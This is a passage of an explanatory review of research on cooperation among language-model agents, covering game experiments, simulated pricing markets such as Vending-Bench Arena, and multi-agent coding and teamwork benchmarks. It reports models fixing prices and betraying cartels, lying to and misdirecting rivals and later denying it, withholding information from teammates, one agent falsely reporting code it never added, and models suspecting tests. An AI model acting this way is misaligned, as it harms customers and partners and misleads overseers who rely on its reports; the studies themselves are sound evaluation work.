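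Some prompts told the models to prioritise collective welfare and others to maximise their own payoff. A second study used reworded prompts that no longer reminded the models whom they faced or asked for their reasoning. The table shows how much more or less each model contributed per round when told it was playing itself.

| Model | Both collective, first study | Both collective, second study | Both selfish, first study | Both selfish, second study |
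|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | −2.25 | −0.47 | +2.98 | +0.15 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | −0.44 | −0.26 | +3.25 | +0.53 |
| Llama 4 Maverick | −1.10 | +0.35 | +1.96 | −0.47 |
| Qwen3 235B | −2.83 | −0.08 | +2.64 | −0.63 |

In the first study, models with selfish instructions gave more to a supposed copy, and models with collective instructions gave less. Long and Teplica say the differences persisted in a slightly weaker form in the second study, but most shrank to a fraction of their size and some changed direction. In a third study, four real copies of one model played together. Under the collective prompt, Claude Sonnet 4 gave as much as 2.5 points more when it was told it was playing itself, whereas in the first study it had given less.

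In *Do LLMs Take Care of Their Own?*, Kundu, Tewolde and colleagues (2026) gave nine models a score from 0 to 100 per cent for how similar they were to the other player, instead of naming the other model. The models then played a single prisoner's dilemma. Without a score, all but GPT-4o defected essentially every time. When given one, six of the nine always defected at 0 per cent, reached full cooperation somewhere between 60 and 80, and always cooperated at 100.

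The models' written reasoning suggests why. Many treated the score as the probability b that the other player would make the same choice, and assumed that player would otherwise defect. With CoopEval's payoffs, cooperating then earns 2b on average and defecting earns 1, so cooperating earns more once b exceeds 50 per cent. A few assumed instead that the other player would otherwise make the opposite choice. Defecting then earns b + 3(1 − b) on average, which raises the threshold to 75 per cent.

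Philosophers dispute this reasoning, because choosing to cooperate doesn't cause the other player to do so. GPT-5.4 mini defected at every level of similarity, which is consistent with this objection. Claude Haiku 4.5's behaviour was harder to explain, because it cooperated 70 per cent of the time at a similarity score of 80 per cent but never at 100 per cent.

A similarity score is a good reason to cooperate only if it helps predict the other player's choice. Kundu and colleagues told some models that the score came from comparing random coin tosses or die rolls. Gemini 3 Flash and Claude Haiku 4.5 still cooperated when the score was high. DeepSeek V4 Pro and Gemma 4 mostly ignored such scores, though they sometimes cooperated when the tosses or rolls matched exactly.

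The researchers also calculated real scores by comparing five models' answers to test questions. With scores based on moral dilemmas or personality questions, the players achieved about 72 per cent of the possible gain from cooperation. With scores based on a very hard academic exam, the same players achieved 2 per cent, because the models' answers differed more. Whether the players cooperated therefore depended largely on which test the researchers chose.

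Similarity can also help when there is no temptation to defect. *Strategic Algorithmic Monoculture* (2026) reports that models did better in coordination games when they knew they were playing an identical copy, including in games where the two had to make different choices.

Identity labels can harm cooperation in such games. Del Giudice, Palma and colleagues (2026), in *Prompted Identity Degrades Cooperation in Multi-Agent LLM Systems*, put 9 to 25 agents from up to five open model families into groups with a shared goal, where no agent gained by favouring its own family. In one game, the agents had to elect a leader by a three-quarters majority within 20 rounds. Each agent voted every round and sent its vote, with a short message, to two others of its choice. In the other game, the agents voted members out until only a few remained.

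When agents could see one another's model families, they split into factions by family, as measured by which agents adopted each other's votes. Factions formed in all 24 set-ups with family labels and in none of the 12 without labels. They also formed around false family labels and meaningless colours. Groups with labels needed 30 per cent more rounds on average and wrote 55 per cent more text, and their success rate fell from 96 to 81 per cent.

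Factions also formed when groups answered hard science questions that had correct answers, and labels lowered the success rate there too. So agents may not have relied on the labels only because they had no other basis for deciding whom to support.

The results are also relevant to Agent Island, where jurors favoured finalists from their own provider without seeing any company names. Agents in Del Giudice and colleagues' unlabelled groups did not sort themselves by model family, so any similarity in writing within a family was not enough to create factions. However, these agents were small open models, and their tasks involved much less conversation than Agent Island.

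### Do the models have a stable disposition?

Rewording a game without changing its payoffs should make little difference to a model with a stable tendency to cooperate. *How a Cooperative-Override Circuit Suppresses Nash Play in Large Language Models* (2026) tested this on four open models. The larger ones almost always cooperated when the options were named "Cooperate" and "Defect", whatever the payoffs. When the researchers renamed the options "Circle" and "Square", all four models switched erratically between them. The smallest model usually defected, but only when it recognised the prisoner's dilemma by name, which suggests that it was recalling the textbook answer.

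Renaming doesn't always have this effect. In *Modeling Human Behavior in the Prisoner's Dilemma with Large Language Models*, several models still cooperated more than people after the options were renamed "blue" and "yellow".

The language of the prompt can also affect cooperation. In a public goods game in *Understanding LLM Agent Behaviours via Game Theory* (2025), cooperation rose with the multiplier, as the incentives would suggest, but collapsed faster with Vietnamese prompts than with English ones. *Payoff scaling shapes cooperation in LLM agents across languages* (2026) notes that earlier studies found effects of language about as large as the differences between models.

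Newer models are also sensitive to wording. In *Identity, Incentives, and Cooperative Behavior for AI*, Perrault and Wilder (2026) tested GPT-5.6 Sol, GLM 5.3 and Claude Fable 5.1 in a simulation where models earn credits to pay for their computing. In one choice, a model could accept shutdown so that another instance would gain 10,000 credits. GPT-5.6 Sol usually accepted if the prompt called the other instance its "continuation" and almost never if the prompt called it a "fork", with the rest of the description unchanged. They conclude that current models lack "very sticky behavioral dispositions" of this kind.

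Some models also suspected a test. GLM 5.3 mentioned the possibility in 19 per cent of its ordinary responses, and in only 46 per cent when the prompt stated that this was an evaluation, so a model may be aware of a test without mentioning it. GPT-5.6 Sol almost never mentioned the possibility, but became much less generous under the evaluation prompt, which also stated that success was measured by the average number of credits a model earned.

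Comparisons under one fixed prompt can still reveal differences between models. In *GT-HarmBench*, Cobben, Huang and colleagues (2026) gave 15 models 490 prisoner's dilemmas written as stories, such as a defence minister's choice between limiting autonomous weapons and racing a rival to deploy them. They also wrote stories for the stag hunt, where cooperating is best if the other player does the same but defecting is safer. The table gives the share of choices that served the two players' joint interest.

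| Model | Prisoner's dilemma | Stag hunt |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 98% | 70% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 75% | 72% |
| GPT-5.2 | 59% | 31% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 18% | 85% |
| Grok 4.1 Fast | 2% | 20% |

The gap between Claude Opus 4.5 and Grok 4.1 Fast is far too large to be noise. When Cobben and colleagues repeated part of the test five times, the prisoner's dilemma scores of the first four models in the table varied by a standard deviation of at most 8 percentage points. Grok's provider had withdrawn it by then, so it could not be retested. Perrault and Wilder also found clear differences between models given identical prompts. Claude Fable 5.1 valued nearly every other model's credits as highly as its own, and making its choices public changed little. GPT-5.6 Sol valued others' credits that highly only for close copies and models with similar goals, and it gave more when future partners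 could see its record.

However, a model's rank in cooperativeness could change from game to game. Gemini 3 Flash was among the least cooperative of the 15 models in the prisoner's dilemma but tied for first in the stag hunt. A player that follows only its own interest would show this pattern, because mutual cooperation is an equilibrium in the stag hunt but not in the prisoner's dilemma. GPT-5.2 did the reverse, cooperating more often in the prisoner's dilemma than in the stag hunt.

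The differences also depend on the format. Cobben and colleagues found that adding explicit payoffs to the stories lowered cooperation, and that most models defected when they saw only the payoffs. Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Gemini 3 Flash were 57 points apart in the prisoner's dilemma stories, but both defected in CoopEval's one-shot games. When those games were repeated, their average payoffs were almost equal, at 0.62 and between 0.63 and 0.65. Someone choosing between these two models would have good reason to expect a difference in negotiations that resemble the stories, but would need a new test for agents instructed to maximise a score.

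## Simulated markets, where cooperation between sellers is collusion

CoopEval's contracts succeeded by raising the players' payoffs. A price-fixing contract between rival shops would also raise the shops' payoffs, but their customers would lose money. Customers are not players in most market exercises, so no score includes their losses. The Southampton entry harmed other entrants, so those losses did appear in the scores.

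### Two sellers

Suppose two sellers offer the same product and each decides how much to make. A unit costs 10, and the price depends on how much they make together:

price = 100 − total output

profit = own output × (price − 10)

If one seller makes 30 units, the other earns most by making 30 too. This is the Nash equilibrium, with a price of 40 and a profit of 900 each. If both restrict their output to 22.5, the price rises to 55 and each earns 1,012.50. Economists call a contest over output a Cournot game, and with these two choices it is a prisoner's dilemma:

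| | Make 22.5 | Make 30 |
|---|---|---|
| Make 22.5 | 1,012.50, 1,012.50 | 843.75, 1,125 |
| Make 30 | 1,125, 843.75 | 900, 900 |

A seller that stops colluding earns the most by producing 33.75 units. The price falls to 43.75, and the seller earns 1,139.06, which is 126.56 more than it would have earned by colluding. Its partner's profit drops to 759.38. If the partner responds by returning to the equilibrium permanently, the seller loses 112.50 in each later round compared with colluding, so after two of these rounds it has lost more than it gained.

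Buyers gain the difference between what the units are worth to them and what they pay, which equals half the square of total output. When the sellers restrict output, this gain falls from 1,800 at the equilibrium to 1,012.50, a loss of 787.50, while the sellers together gain 225. An exercise that scored only joint profit would record a 12.5 per cent improvement, even though buyers and sellers combined lose 562.50.

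### Language models that set prices

People worried about collusion between programs before language models existed. *Institutional AI* (2026) describes earlier experiments in which pricing programs that learned by trial and error reached prices above the competitive level without communicating. Economists doubted that firms would use such programs, because competitors can easily exploit them and they need long and costly training, whereas language models come already trained.

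In *Algorithmic Collusion by Large Language Models*, Fish, Gonczarowski and Shorrer (2024) put two language-model agents in charge of rival firms for 300 periods. In each period both agents set a price, then each saw both prices and its own firm's sales and profit. They could keep notes but could not send messages. Their instructions were to maximise long-run profit, and did not suggest colluding or mention that the rival was a computer.

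The products were similar but not identical, so the cheaper firm did not take every customer. With a unit cost of 1, the single-period equilibrium price is 1.47, which gives each firm a profit of 22.3. A monopolist that owned both firms would charge 1.92 and make 33.7 from each.

The researchers ran GPT-4 agents 21 times with each of two sets of instructions. The first set reminded the agents not to undermine profitability. The second encouraged them to try risky or aggressive options and mentioned that undercutting a competitor usually leads to more sales. Over the last 50 periods, prices were above the equilibrium under both sets, but they were markedly higher under the first, where total profits came close to the monopoly level. When asked, agents with the first set also answered that a lower price would sell more, so the second set gave them no new information.

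A shopkeeper could write either set of instructions in good faith. Asking the model for reassurance wouldn't help much, because GPT-4 told Fish and colleagues in a separate chat that it would not help a user collude, yet it set prices above the competitive level in their simulated market.

In some runs, agents with the first instructions charged more than a monopolist would, which lowers both firms' profits. At least some of the high prices were therefore errors rather than skilful coordination.

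To find out why the agents kept prices up, the researchers restarted the runs from early periods and replaced an agent's plans with a single sentence. Sentences about avoiding price wars raised the agent's next price by 0.039 on average, and sentences about undercutting lowered it by 0.038. Each replacement also erased the agent's other notes, but that can't explain the opposite effects, so the plans did influence prices. However, the effect of the price-war sentences is only about a tenth of the gap between the equilibrium and monopoly prices, and only 239 of the 88,419 sentences in the agents' plans mention price wars.

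Fish and colleagues obtained similar results when the market had random noise, when the firms were unequal, and when different pricing agents competed. The August 2026 version of the paper adds GPT-5.2, so the finding is not limited to a model from 2023. But the market is very simple, and real sellers would face new competitors and changing costs.

### From equilibrium to joint gain

Yao, Chen and Zhang (2026), in *Competition and Cooperation of LLM Agents in Games*, studied an output game with the same structure as the two-seller example. Each agent's payoff was its output × (15 − total output), so the quantities are one-sixth of those in the example. In equilibrium each agent produces 5, and their combined payoff is highest when each produces 3.75.

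Two agents running on Google's Gemini Pro both began with an output of 5. One cut to 4 in the second round and then to 3.75. Its partner followed, and by round 5 both were producing 3.75. One agent raised its output to 4.5 in round 9 and to 5.25 in the last round, when its partner could no longer retaliate.

The researchers also took control of one agent's partner. When they raised the partner's output to 5.625, the most profitable deviation from collusion, the agent raised its own to 5. When they cut the partner's output to 2.5, the agent returned to 3.75. Yao and colleagues interpret this as punishment followed by forgiveness. The agent's most profitable reply to 5.625 would have been about 4.7, so choosing 5 slightly reduced its own profit as well as hurting its partner, which is consistent with punishment. But 5 is also the ordinary equilibrium output, and the agent may just have gone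 back to it.

In the other game, agents bid for shares of a network's capacity. With two equal agents, each bids 0.5 at equilibrium and gets a payoff of 0.5. If both bid 0.1, they get the same shares and each gets a payoff of 0.9. The agents learned to bid low, which regulators might call bid-rigging. The paper calls the result the social optimum, but that is true only if we ignore the network's income, which falls from 1 to 0.2 when both agents bid 0.1.

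The paper's printed prompt for the network game also explains that lowering bids together benefits everyone, and advises the agent to signal with a low bid, match a partner that cooperates and punish one that doesn't. Agents told to consider only the current round settled at the equilibrium. Those with a longer horizon but no such advice changed their actions slowly, and their final actions depended on their starting ones. So the experiment shows that the model can carry out a collusive strategy, but is weak evidence that it would look for one.

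Cooperation also broke down in larger groups when the agents could see only the group's total. An agent can calculate its own profit from the total, but can't tell which agents defected. Agents whose payoffs differed greatly also stopped cooperating and chose whatever was best for themselves.

### Vending-Bench Arena

Neither experiment let the agents talk or do anything except choose a number. *Vending-Bench 2*, from the San Francisco company Andon Labs, describes a much richer simulation, in which a model starts with $500 and has a simulated year to make money from a vending machine. It finds suppliers on the internet, haggles with them by email, stocks the machine and sets prices. Some suppliers try to cheat it, and others go out of business. The game ends early if the model fails to pay a $2 daily fee for more than ten days in a row. Andon Labs tells the model in its prompt that it will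 be judged only by its final bank balance.

In the Arena version, several models run machines at the same location. They can email and trade with one another, but each has its own score. Andon Labs' *Opus 5.5, GPT-6 Sol and Grok 4.7 on Vending-Bench* (2026) gives these average final balances for the round published in September 2026:

| Model | Alone (six runs) | Arena (four games) |
|---|---|---|
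| GPT-6 Sol | $14,428 | $10,530 |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | $9,235 | $8,094 |
| Grok 4.7 | $10,537 | $7,930 |

GPT-6 Sol won three of the four games. The other two models finished too close together for their order to mean much. None of the three colluded, although Grok lied to its rivals. Opus 5.5 considered collusion about thirty times and rejected it each time.

Models did collude on prices in earlier rounds. In February, Claude Opus 4.6 organised a price agreement that raised bottled water to $3, according to Futurism's *AIs Controlling Vending Machines Start Cartel After Being Told to Maximize Profits*. It also sent competitors to expensive suppliers, denied this months later, and sold chocolate bars at a large markup to rivals that had run short. Claude Opus 4.8 still joined price cartels, but less often, according to Andon Labs' *Opus 4.8 on Vending-Bench* (2026). In a later round against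 Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.5, only Claude Fable 5 started price collusion. Andon Labs' *Fable 5 on Vending-Bench* quotes its plan to make a rival depend on it for supplies, which would have let it dictate the rival's prices.

These agreements were fragile. In the July round, GPT-5.6 Sol, Claude Opus 5 and Kimi K3 knew that their rivals were AI systems but not which models they were. Inc. Russia, a business news site, reports that Sol proposed a minimum price of $2.15 for drinks that cost the sellers $1.50, then charged $2.14 once the others had agreed. Opus's water sales fell to zero overnight. When Opus matched Sol's price the next day, Sol complained to the simulated management and asked for a penalty or disqualification. Management accepted complaints throughout the round but never acted on them.

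Opus 5 proposed or joined cartels in all six of its games. It offered rivals wholesale discounts if they charged the retail prices it wanted, and threatened a price war if they refused. TechRepublic's *Claude Opus 5 Vending Test Shows Profit-Driven AI Risks* reports that the model recognised that fixing prices could break American competition law, but later moved towards similar arrangements. It broke 11 truces, compared with two for Sol and one for Kimi.

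Collusion did not clearly increase the sellers' earnings. TechFeed, a Japanese news aggregator, gives approximate final balances of $7,400 for Sol, $7,000 for Opus and $3,200 for Kimi. Their total was about $17,600, compared with about $26,600 for the September entrants, which did not collude. The September models were newer and may have been better at business, so this comparison can't show how collusion affected earnings.

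It is also hard to say how much Claude changed between Opus 5 and Opus 5.5. A cartel needs at least two willing members, and Opus 5.5 faced different rivals, so its repeated refusals are better evidence of a change than the absence of cartels. Andon Labs could separate the effect of the rivals by running Opus 5.5 in place of Opus 5 against the July competitors.

### Agreement or parallel pricing?

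Rival sellers can charge the same high price without having agreed to. Their costs may have risen, each may have noticed that the others don't undercut it, or some may be poor at finding the most profitable price. How they arrived at the price matters outside the laboratory because, as the economist Timo Klein has warned, existing law is least suited to collusion that algorithms learn by themselves.

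Messages between sellers are the most direct evidence of collusion. When one agent proposes a minimum price and another accepts, they have made an agreement, even if they later break it. Sol's one-cent betrayal shows that an evaluator must also check prices, because an agreement may have no effect on buyers or last only a day. Messages that contain no agreement are weaker evidence that the sellers aren't colluding, because agents can signal through prices alone, much as the Southampton programs signalled through their moves. *Institutional AI* cites a 2024 experiment in which language-model firms divided up a market by specialising in different products, without communicating directly.

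A model's private reasoning can provide some of the missing evidence, and Andon Labs relies on it to count the times Opus 5.5 rejected collusion. Such evidence is more convincing when changing the written plans also changes the prices, as Fish and colleagues found.

Evaluators can also study how a seller responds when its rival cuts its price. Sellers that are keeping prices high together need some way to make such cuts unprofitable. In the pricing experiment, when a rival cut its price by 10 cents, an agent with the first instructions charged about 1 cent less in the next period, and about 2 cents less in the long run if the rival kept its price low. The researchers call this consistent with a scheme of rewards and punishments, but competing sellers also respond to price cuts. In this market, a seller that always chose its most profitable reply to the rival's last price would cut its own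 by about 4 cents. Evaluators therefore can't tell punishment from competition by the reaction alone. The level of prices is better evidence, since two sellers that always chose such replies would have ended up at the equilibrium price.

A price cut that the evaluator imposes, like the change in output that Yao and colleagues forced on one agent's partner, is more informative than one that happens during play, because nothing else in the market has changed. An agent that is punishing its rival should cut its own price further than the most profitable reply would, and stop once the rival returns to the shared price. This test would miss sellers that have divided the market between them and have no shared price to defend. It would also miss two sellers that never consider undercutting each other, though buyers would pay just as much. To detect the second kind, an evaluator could pair the agent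 with a program whose price never changes. If the agent doesn't undercut a rival that can't retaliate, it probably doesn't know how to compete.

The third approach is to run the same market with and without messages. If prices fall when the agents can't talk, talking was helping to keep them up. If prices stay high, as in the pricing experiment, the agents don't need an explicit agreement. But switching off email in the Arena would also stop rivals from trading goods and cut models off from their suppliers, so the evaluator would have to block only messages between competitors about prices. Even then, two copies of one model might settle on the same price because they reason alike. Replacing one copy with a different model would help test for this.

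All these tests are easier in a market where the evaluator can calculate the competitive price. The Arena has no formula for that price, so a drink at $2.15 could be a cartel price or a fair one, and the evaluator has to rely mostly on the messages to detect collusion.

Inc. Russia notes that the July entrants also knew they were in a simulation, and that the results are closer to individual observations than to a firm comparison of models. According to 新智元's *AI开售货机一年 Claude猜考场排第12* (2026), Claude Fable 5.2 recognised the solo version in November, recalled the paper that describes it, and suspected that failing suppliers and complaining customers were part of the test. A model that suspects it is being tested might refuse to join a cartel because it thinks someone is watching, or join one because it thinks no real customer will pay the higher prices.

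Andon Labs has since started *Make Me a Million-Bench*, a contest with real money in which AI systems invent their own businesses and compete to make the most profit. The early entrants include Santa Picked Up, with four sales and a loss of $177, and Same Day Funeral Programs, with two sales and a loss of $503. These two businesses have real customers but are unlikely to share any, so they have no common price to fix.

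## Pairs and teams of systems compared with one system alone, from 2025

Systems working together on a task share a goal, unlike sellers in the same market, which have reasons both to cooperate and to compete. So if two partners do worse than one would alone, conflicting interests are not the obvious explanation.

### Half a maze each

Davidson and colleagues compared three conditions in their maze exercise, with 100 attempts per model in each:

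| Condition | What the model has | What a drop from the row above suggests |
|---|---|---|
| Alone, whole maze | one complete map | |
| Alone, split maze | both half-maps | trouble combining split information |
| With a copy of itself | one half-map and its partner's messages | trouble working with a partner |

The models could score points without finishing. If the shortest route has a steps and the models stop b steps from the goal, then

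score = (a − b) / a

A pair that stops two steps short on an eight-step route scores 0.75, and a pair that ends further from the goal than it started scores less than zero. GPT-4.1 extracted the agreed route from each conversation, and the researchers checked it under many coordinate systems so that pairs didn't lose points for unusual notation.

About half of the 32 models scored close to 1 when working alone with the whole maze. About a third did significantly worse when given the maze as two half-maps. Working with a partner lowered scores especially sharply for distilled models, such as GPT-5 nano, which developers train to imitate larger ones.

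Two copies of xAI's Grok 3 gave coordinates in different orders. The first put the row before the column and reported a clear path at (1, 2), while the second put the column first and reported a wall there. Comparing the start at (1, 1) and the goal at (5, 5) didn't expose the mismatch, because those coordinates read the same either way. The first copy then agreed that (1, 2) was a wall, although its own map showed a path.

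Who speaks first also matters. The table gives the average scores of three OpenAI models.

| First speaker | Partner: o3 | Partner: GPT-4.1 | Partner: GPT-4.1 mini |
|---|---|---|---|
| o3 | 0.88 | 0.76 | 0.77 |
| GPT-4.1 | 0.76 | 0.55 | 0.50 |
| GPT-4.1 mini | 0.62 | 0.42 | 0.39 |

o3 and GPT-4.1 mini score 0.77 together if o3 opens and 0.62 if GPT-4.1 mini does. Neither order matches two copies of o3, even though o3 can veto any bad move. In one example, o3 opened by listing every cell on its map with coordinates and stating that the row came first. In another, GPT-4.1 mini opened by suggesting a step to the right. o3 agreed and carried on one step at a time, without first establishing a shared map.

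Davidson and colleagues helped weak pairs by having o3 write the opening message and then replacing it with a copy of GPT-4.1 mini. That message closed much of the gap between two copies of GPT-4.1 mini and a pair that kept o3 throughout. o3 had seen only half the maze, so its message can't have contained the answer. Bringing in o3 after two weaker models had talked for several turns helped less.

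A good partner also has to disagree when the other model is wrong. Grok 3 mini, a small model that xAI reportedly did not distil from a larger one, scored 0.90 with a copy of itself. When Gemini 2.5 Flash told it that a cell was a wall, Grok 3 mini pointed out that Gemini had earlier described the same cell as a path, and Gemini replied that it had misread its own map. In a similar dispute, Grok 3 had given way even though it was right.

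As in other tests of ad hoc teamwork, the score depends on the partner. Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite scored 0.61 when it opened a conversation with the larger Gemini 2.5 Flash, but only 0.36 with GPT-4.1. All 32 models date from 2025 or earlier, and the best of them lost little by working in pairs, so the gap between working alone and in pairs may be smaller for newer models.

### When helping is free

The maze gives a model no reason to hold back, so a failing pair was probably unable to cooperate. *More Capable, Less Cooperative?* (Yadav, Black and Sourbut, 2026) describes an exercise that can also reveal unwillingness. Ten agents, all copies of one model, play for 20 rounds. Each starts with a different set of pieces of information, drawn from a total of 100. Each agent always has two tasks, and each task requires four particular pieces. A public list shows which agents hold which pieces. Agents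 can request and send pieces for free, and the sender keeps any piece it sends. All of them are instructed to maximise the group's total revenue.

The best policy is for each agent to ask for everything it needs, send whatever others ask for and submit each task as soon as it can. Under this policy a task takes two rounds, so ten agents with two tasks each should complete about 200 tasks (10 × 2 × 10). A program that followed the policy averaged 204. o3 completed 34 tasks, or 17 per cent of the program's average, while the weaker o3-mini completed 103, or 50 per cent.

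A low total could mean that agents didn't send what others needed, or that they were bad at asking and submitting. The researchers automated one side of the exchange at a time to separate these explanations. In one version, the system requested every missing piece on the agents' behalf, and the agents decided whether to send it. In the other, the system truthfully answered every request, and the agents only had to ask and submit. The table gives the results for six of the eight models, as a percentage of the best group result.

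| Model | Nothing automated | Asking automated | Answering automated |
|---|---|---|---|
| o3 | 17% | 15% | 95% |
| o3-mini | 50% | 17% | 92% |
| GPT-5 mini | 39% | 19% | 95% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 65% | 91% | 80% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 79% | 99% | 89% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 31% | 86% | 26% |

When the system answered every request, o3 came close to the maximum, so it could request pieces and submit. Output collapsed when o3 had to decide whether to send pieces itself. Gemini 2.5 Flash, by contrast, was good at answering requests but bad at making them.

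Yadav and colleagues conclude that o3, o3-mini and GPT-5 mini withheld information. This fits o3 and GPT-5 mini, which sent only 60 and 45 truthful pieces for every 100 requests when nothing was automated. But o3-mini sent 95, and its output fell by two-thirds once the system made the requests automatically. A model simply unwilling to help would not have sent so much before the change. Something about the automatic requests, such as their number or form, may have led o3-mini to neglect them.

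The agents also wrote private notes before acting. The researchers analysed 8,807 of these and attributed the failures in the weaker groups mainly to deliberate strategy, though they acknowledged that a model's notes may rationalise a choice instead of causing it. Withholding earned an agent nothing, but it would make sense if the agent's goal was to finish ahead of the others.

A small bonus for each truthful piece of information helped models that withheld information, and explicit instructions to ask, send and submit roughly doubled the output of models that had trouble carrying out the task. Hiding how many tasks each agent had completed helped some models and hurt others.

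The paper's title suggests that more capable models may cooperate less. Across the eight models, the correlation between general ability and group output was 0.16, but with so few models the true value could be anywhere from about −0.6 to 0.8. The difference between o3 and o3-mini is real, but it doesn't establish a trend in either direction.

### Two programmers

*CooperBench* (Khatua, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) tests pairs of coding agents on a more practical job. Each agent has to add a different feature to the same software without seeing the other's assignment. The agents work at the same time in separate copies of the code and can message each other. The evaluators then merge both agents' changes and run the tests for both features. The pair succeeds only if every test passes. In the solo baseline, one agent adds both features.

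The 652 tasks come from 12 open-source projects. The researchers wrote a joint solution for each set of features, which showed that every task was possible, but the separate reference solutions would have clashed in 77 per cent of the tasks. Khatua and colleagues say that earlier tests of teamwork, such as MultiAgentBench (2025), typically make agents take turns or let them see the same things.

Pairs of agents running on GPT-5 or Claude Sonnet 4.5 succeeded in about 25 per cent of tasks, roughly half the rate for a single agent. Each agent could take up to 100 actions, and raising the limit didn't improve results, so a shortage of computing doesn't explain the gap. Trivial clashes, such as different indentation, don't explain it either, because the evaluators used a small model to resolve them.

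Agents spent up to a fifth of their steps on messages, which made the changes easier to merge but did not significantly raise the success rate. If an agent's first message contained a plan, the two sets of changes clashed 29 per cent of the time, compared with 52 per cent otherwise. Successful agents also mentioned more line numbers and file names. But two agents can agree on who edits which lines and still write code that doesn't work together. In one case the agents carefully divided up the file but never discussed what values their code should use.

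The researchers read 50 failed attempts to find out what had gone wrong. In 42 per cent, one agent had clearly said what it was doing, and the other carried on as if that work didn't exist. In 32 per cent, an agent failed to do what it had promised or made promises its partner couldn't check. The remaining 26 per cent involved poor communication, such as unanswered questions.

In CooperBench, one agent said it would add a check at lines 100–104 and later reported that it had, but the merged program contained no such check. Its partner couldn't verify the report because it couldn't open the other agent's copy of the code. Human programmers can usually look at a colleague's work. The gap in CooperBench therefore measures cooperation between agents that can't check each other's claims, and it might shrink if they could inspect each other's changes.

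Khatua and colleagues also tried larger groups on 46 of the tasks. Success fell from 68.6 per cent with two agents to 46.5 with three and 30.0 with four. Some decline is inevitable if each agent adds a feature, because more features have to work. If each feature succeeded independently, the two-agent result would imply a success rate of 83 per cent per feature, which would give 57 per cent for three features together and 47 per cent for four. The observed rates are lower, which suggests that coordination became harder. The number of pairs may be relevant, since any pair can clash, and two agents form one pair, three form three and four form six.

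### Larger teams on an equal budget

Comparisons between a team and a single agent are easy to get wrong when the team uses more computing. If an agent solves 40 per cent of problems in one attempt, and a reliable test shows when it has succeeded, it would solve 64 per cent with two independent attempts (1 − 0.6²). A team of two that solves 55 per cent therefore does better than one agent making a single attempt, but worse than one agent with the team's computing budget.

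Kim, Gu and colleagues (2025), in *Towards a Science of Scaling Agent Systems*, compared a single agent with four types of team, using nine models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic on up to six kinds of task. In an independent team, the members never communicate, and a final step joins their answers without comparing them. In a centralised team, a coordinator assigns the work and checks the results. Members of a decentralised team discuss the task with one another, and a hybrid team has both a coordinator and some discussion. To make the comparison fair, the researchers gave every arrangement the same tools, instructions and maximum total number of steps, so each team member had fewer steps than an agent working alone.

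The table shows average success rates in the paper's revised version, which covers 260 combinations of model, task and arrangement.

| Task | One agent | Independent team | Centralised team |
|---|---|---|---|
| Financial analysis | 35% | 55% | 63% |
| Finding information on web pages | 32% | 21% | 32% |
| Office work | 63% | 56% | 62% |
| Using a computer's command line | 34% | 35% | 28% |
| Repairing software | 52% | 44% | 51% |
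| Making items in Minecraft | 57% | 17% | 28% |

Every type of team did better than a single agent at financial analysis and worse in Minecraft. The average change across all tasks and types of team was a loss of 0.3 per cent, but individual results varied very widely.

The agents' logs help to explain these results. A financial question often breaks into parts that several agents can study at once, with one reading the news about a merger, another reading the company's official filings and a third looking at the effect on operations. In Minecraft, a single agent looked up the recipe for a wall, moved the materials into place and crafted the wall. The centralised team gave the recipe to one agent, the list of materials to another and the crafting to a third. The first two jobs were hardly necessary, and the agents used much of their budget reporting to one another.

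Kim and colleagues also propose a rule of thumb that teams tend to do worse than a single agent once that agent succeeds more than about 45 per cent of the time. Their results fit this rule only loosely. Decentralised teams did slightly better at office work, where a single agent already succeeded 63 per cent of the time, and centralised teams did worse at command-line tasks, where it succeeded only 34 per cent of the time. Whether the work divides into separate parts seems to be a better predictor of when teams help.

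Their full statistical model chose the best arrangement in 87 per cent of held-out cases, but those cases came from the same six sets of tasks, so it may do worse on new kinds of work. The software and command-line tests used only 20 problems for each combination, so small differences there need caution, and one between 52 and 51 per cent is meaningless.

An equal number of steps doesn't guarantee equal computing either. The researchers estimate that, to match a single agent's performance, the teams needed 1.6 to 6.2 times as many tokens (the word fragments that models read and write). The extra tokens may account for part of the teams' gain in financial analysis, but in Minecraft the teams did worse even with them.

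### How errors spread

The paper's most striking number is that independent teams amplified errors 17.2 times, compared with 4.4 times for centralised teams. This doesn't mean that independent teams gave 17 times as many wrong answers. It is an estimate, based on the tokens in the agents' logs, of how much extra work came from failures of coordination. Kim and colleagues also use a simpler measure:

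error amplification = team's failure rate / single agent's failure rate

At repairing software, a single agent failed 47.8 per cent of the time and an independent team 55.6 per cent, a ratio of 1.16. Across the tasks, this ratio was typically between 1.1 and 1.3. Teams in which an agent checks the work do better on both measures. But the log-based measure, which gives larger values, no longer helped to predict success once the researchers took other features of the teams into account.

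They sorted the errors using a taxonomy that Cemri, Pan and colleagues published in 2025 in *Why Do Multi-Agent LLM Systems Fail?* It divides 14 types of failure into three groups: problems in how the designer specified the system, misalignment between agents, and inadequate checking of results. Cemri's team reported that agreement between annotators, measured by kappa, was 0.88, where 1 is perfect. In CooperBench, an agent that ignored its partner's question would belong to the second group. An evaluator who merged two programs without testing them would add a failure from the third group.

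A developer can use a taxonomy like this to decide where to look for problems, but counting failures can't show how much worse a team performs than a single agent. A single agent can also misread its instructions or forget to check its answer, so identifying the failures that teamwork adds requires a comparison with one agent working alone.

### Teams of current models

Most of the models in these studies date from 2025. In November 2026 the company Skillprint announced results for newer ones, including GPT-6 Astra, Claude Fable 5.1 and Kimi K3. Skillprint's *Which AI Collaborates Best with Humans?* (2026) describes a video game in which a virtual rope connects the players, who have to jump and climb through eight levels together. Teams of different AI models won 14 per cent of their games, while human teams won 84 per cent.

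The difference in win rates is too large to be chance, even though the human figure rests on only 25 games and could plausibly be anywhere from 65 to 94 per cent. But the game also requires good timing and a sense of where one is on the screen. A model that can't jump a gap on its own will fail with any partner, so the win rate can't separate bad teamwork from bad play. Skillprint also reports that AI teams won less often as they grew from two players to three and four, but this may be only because a longer chain of players is harder to move. Mixed teams of two people and one AI agent did better when a person directed the strategy, which resembles the advantage of a strong opening speaker in the maze.

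*When the Mythical Man-Month Meets Agentic Web Systems* (2026) examines token use in larger teams of agents that build web applications. Each agent used the fewest tokens in teams of about eight and more in larger teams, but the team's total kept growing as agents were added. For example, if one agent working alone used 100 units and each of eight used 40, the team would use 320. The extra tokens may be worthwhile if the team finishes sooner or produces something better, but tokens per agent don't measure speed or quality.

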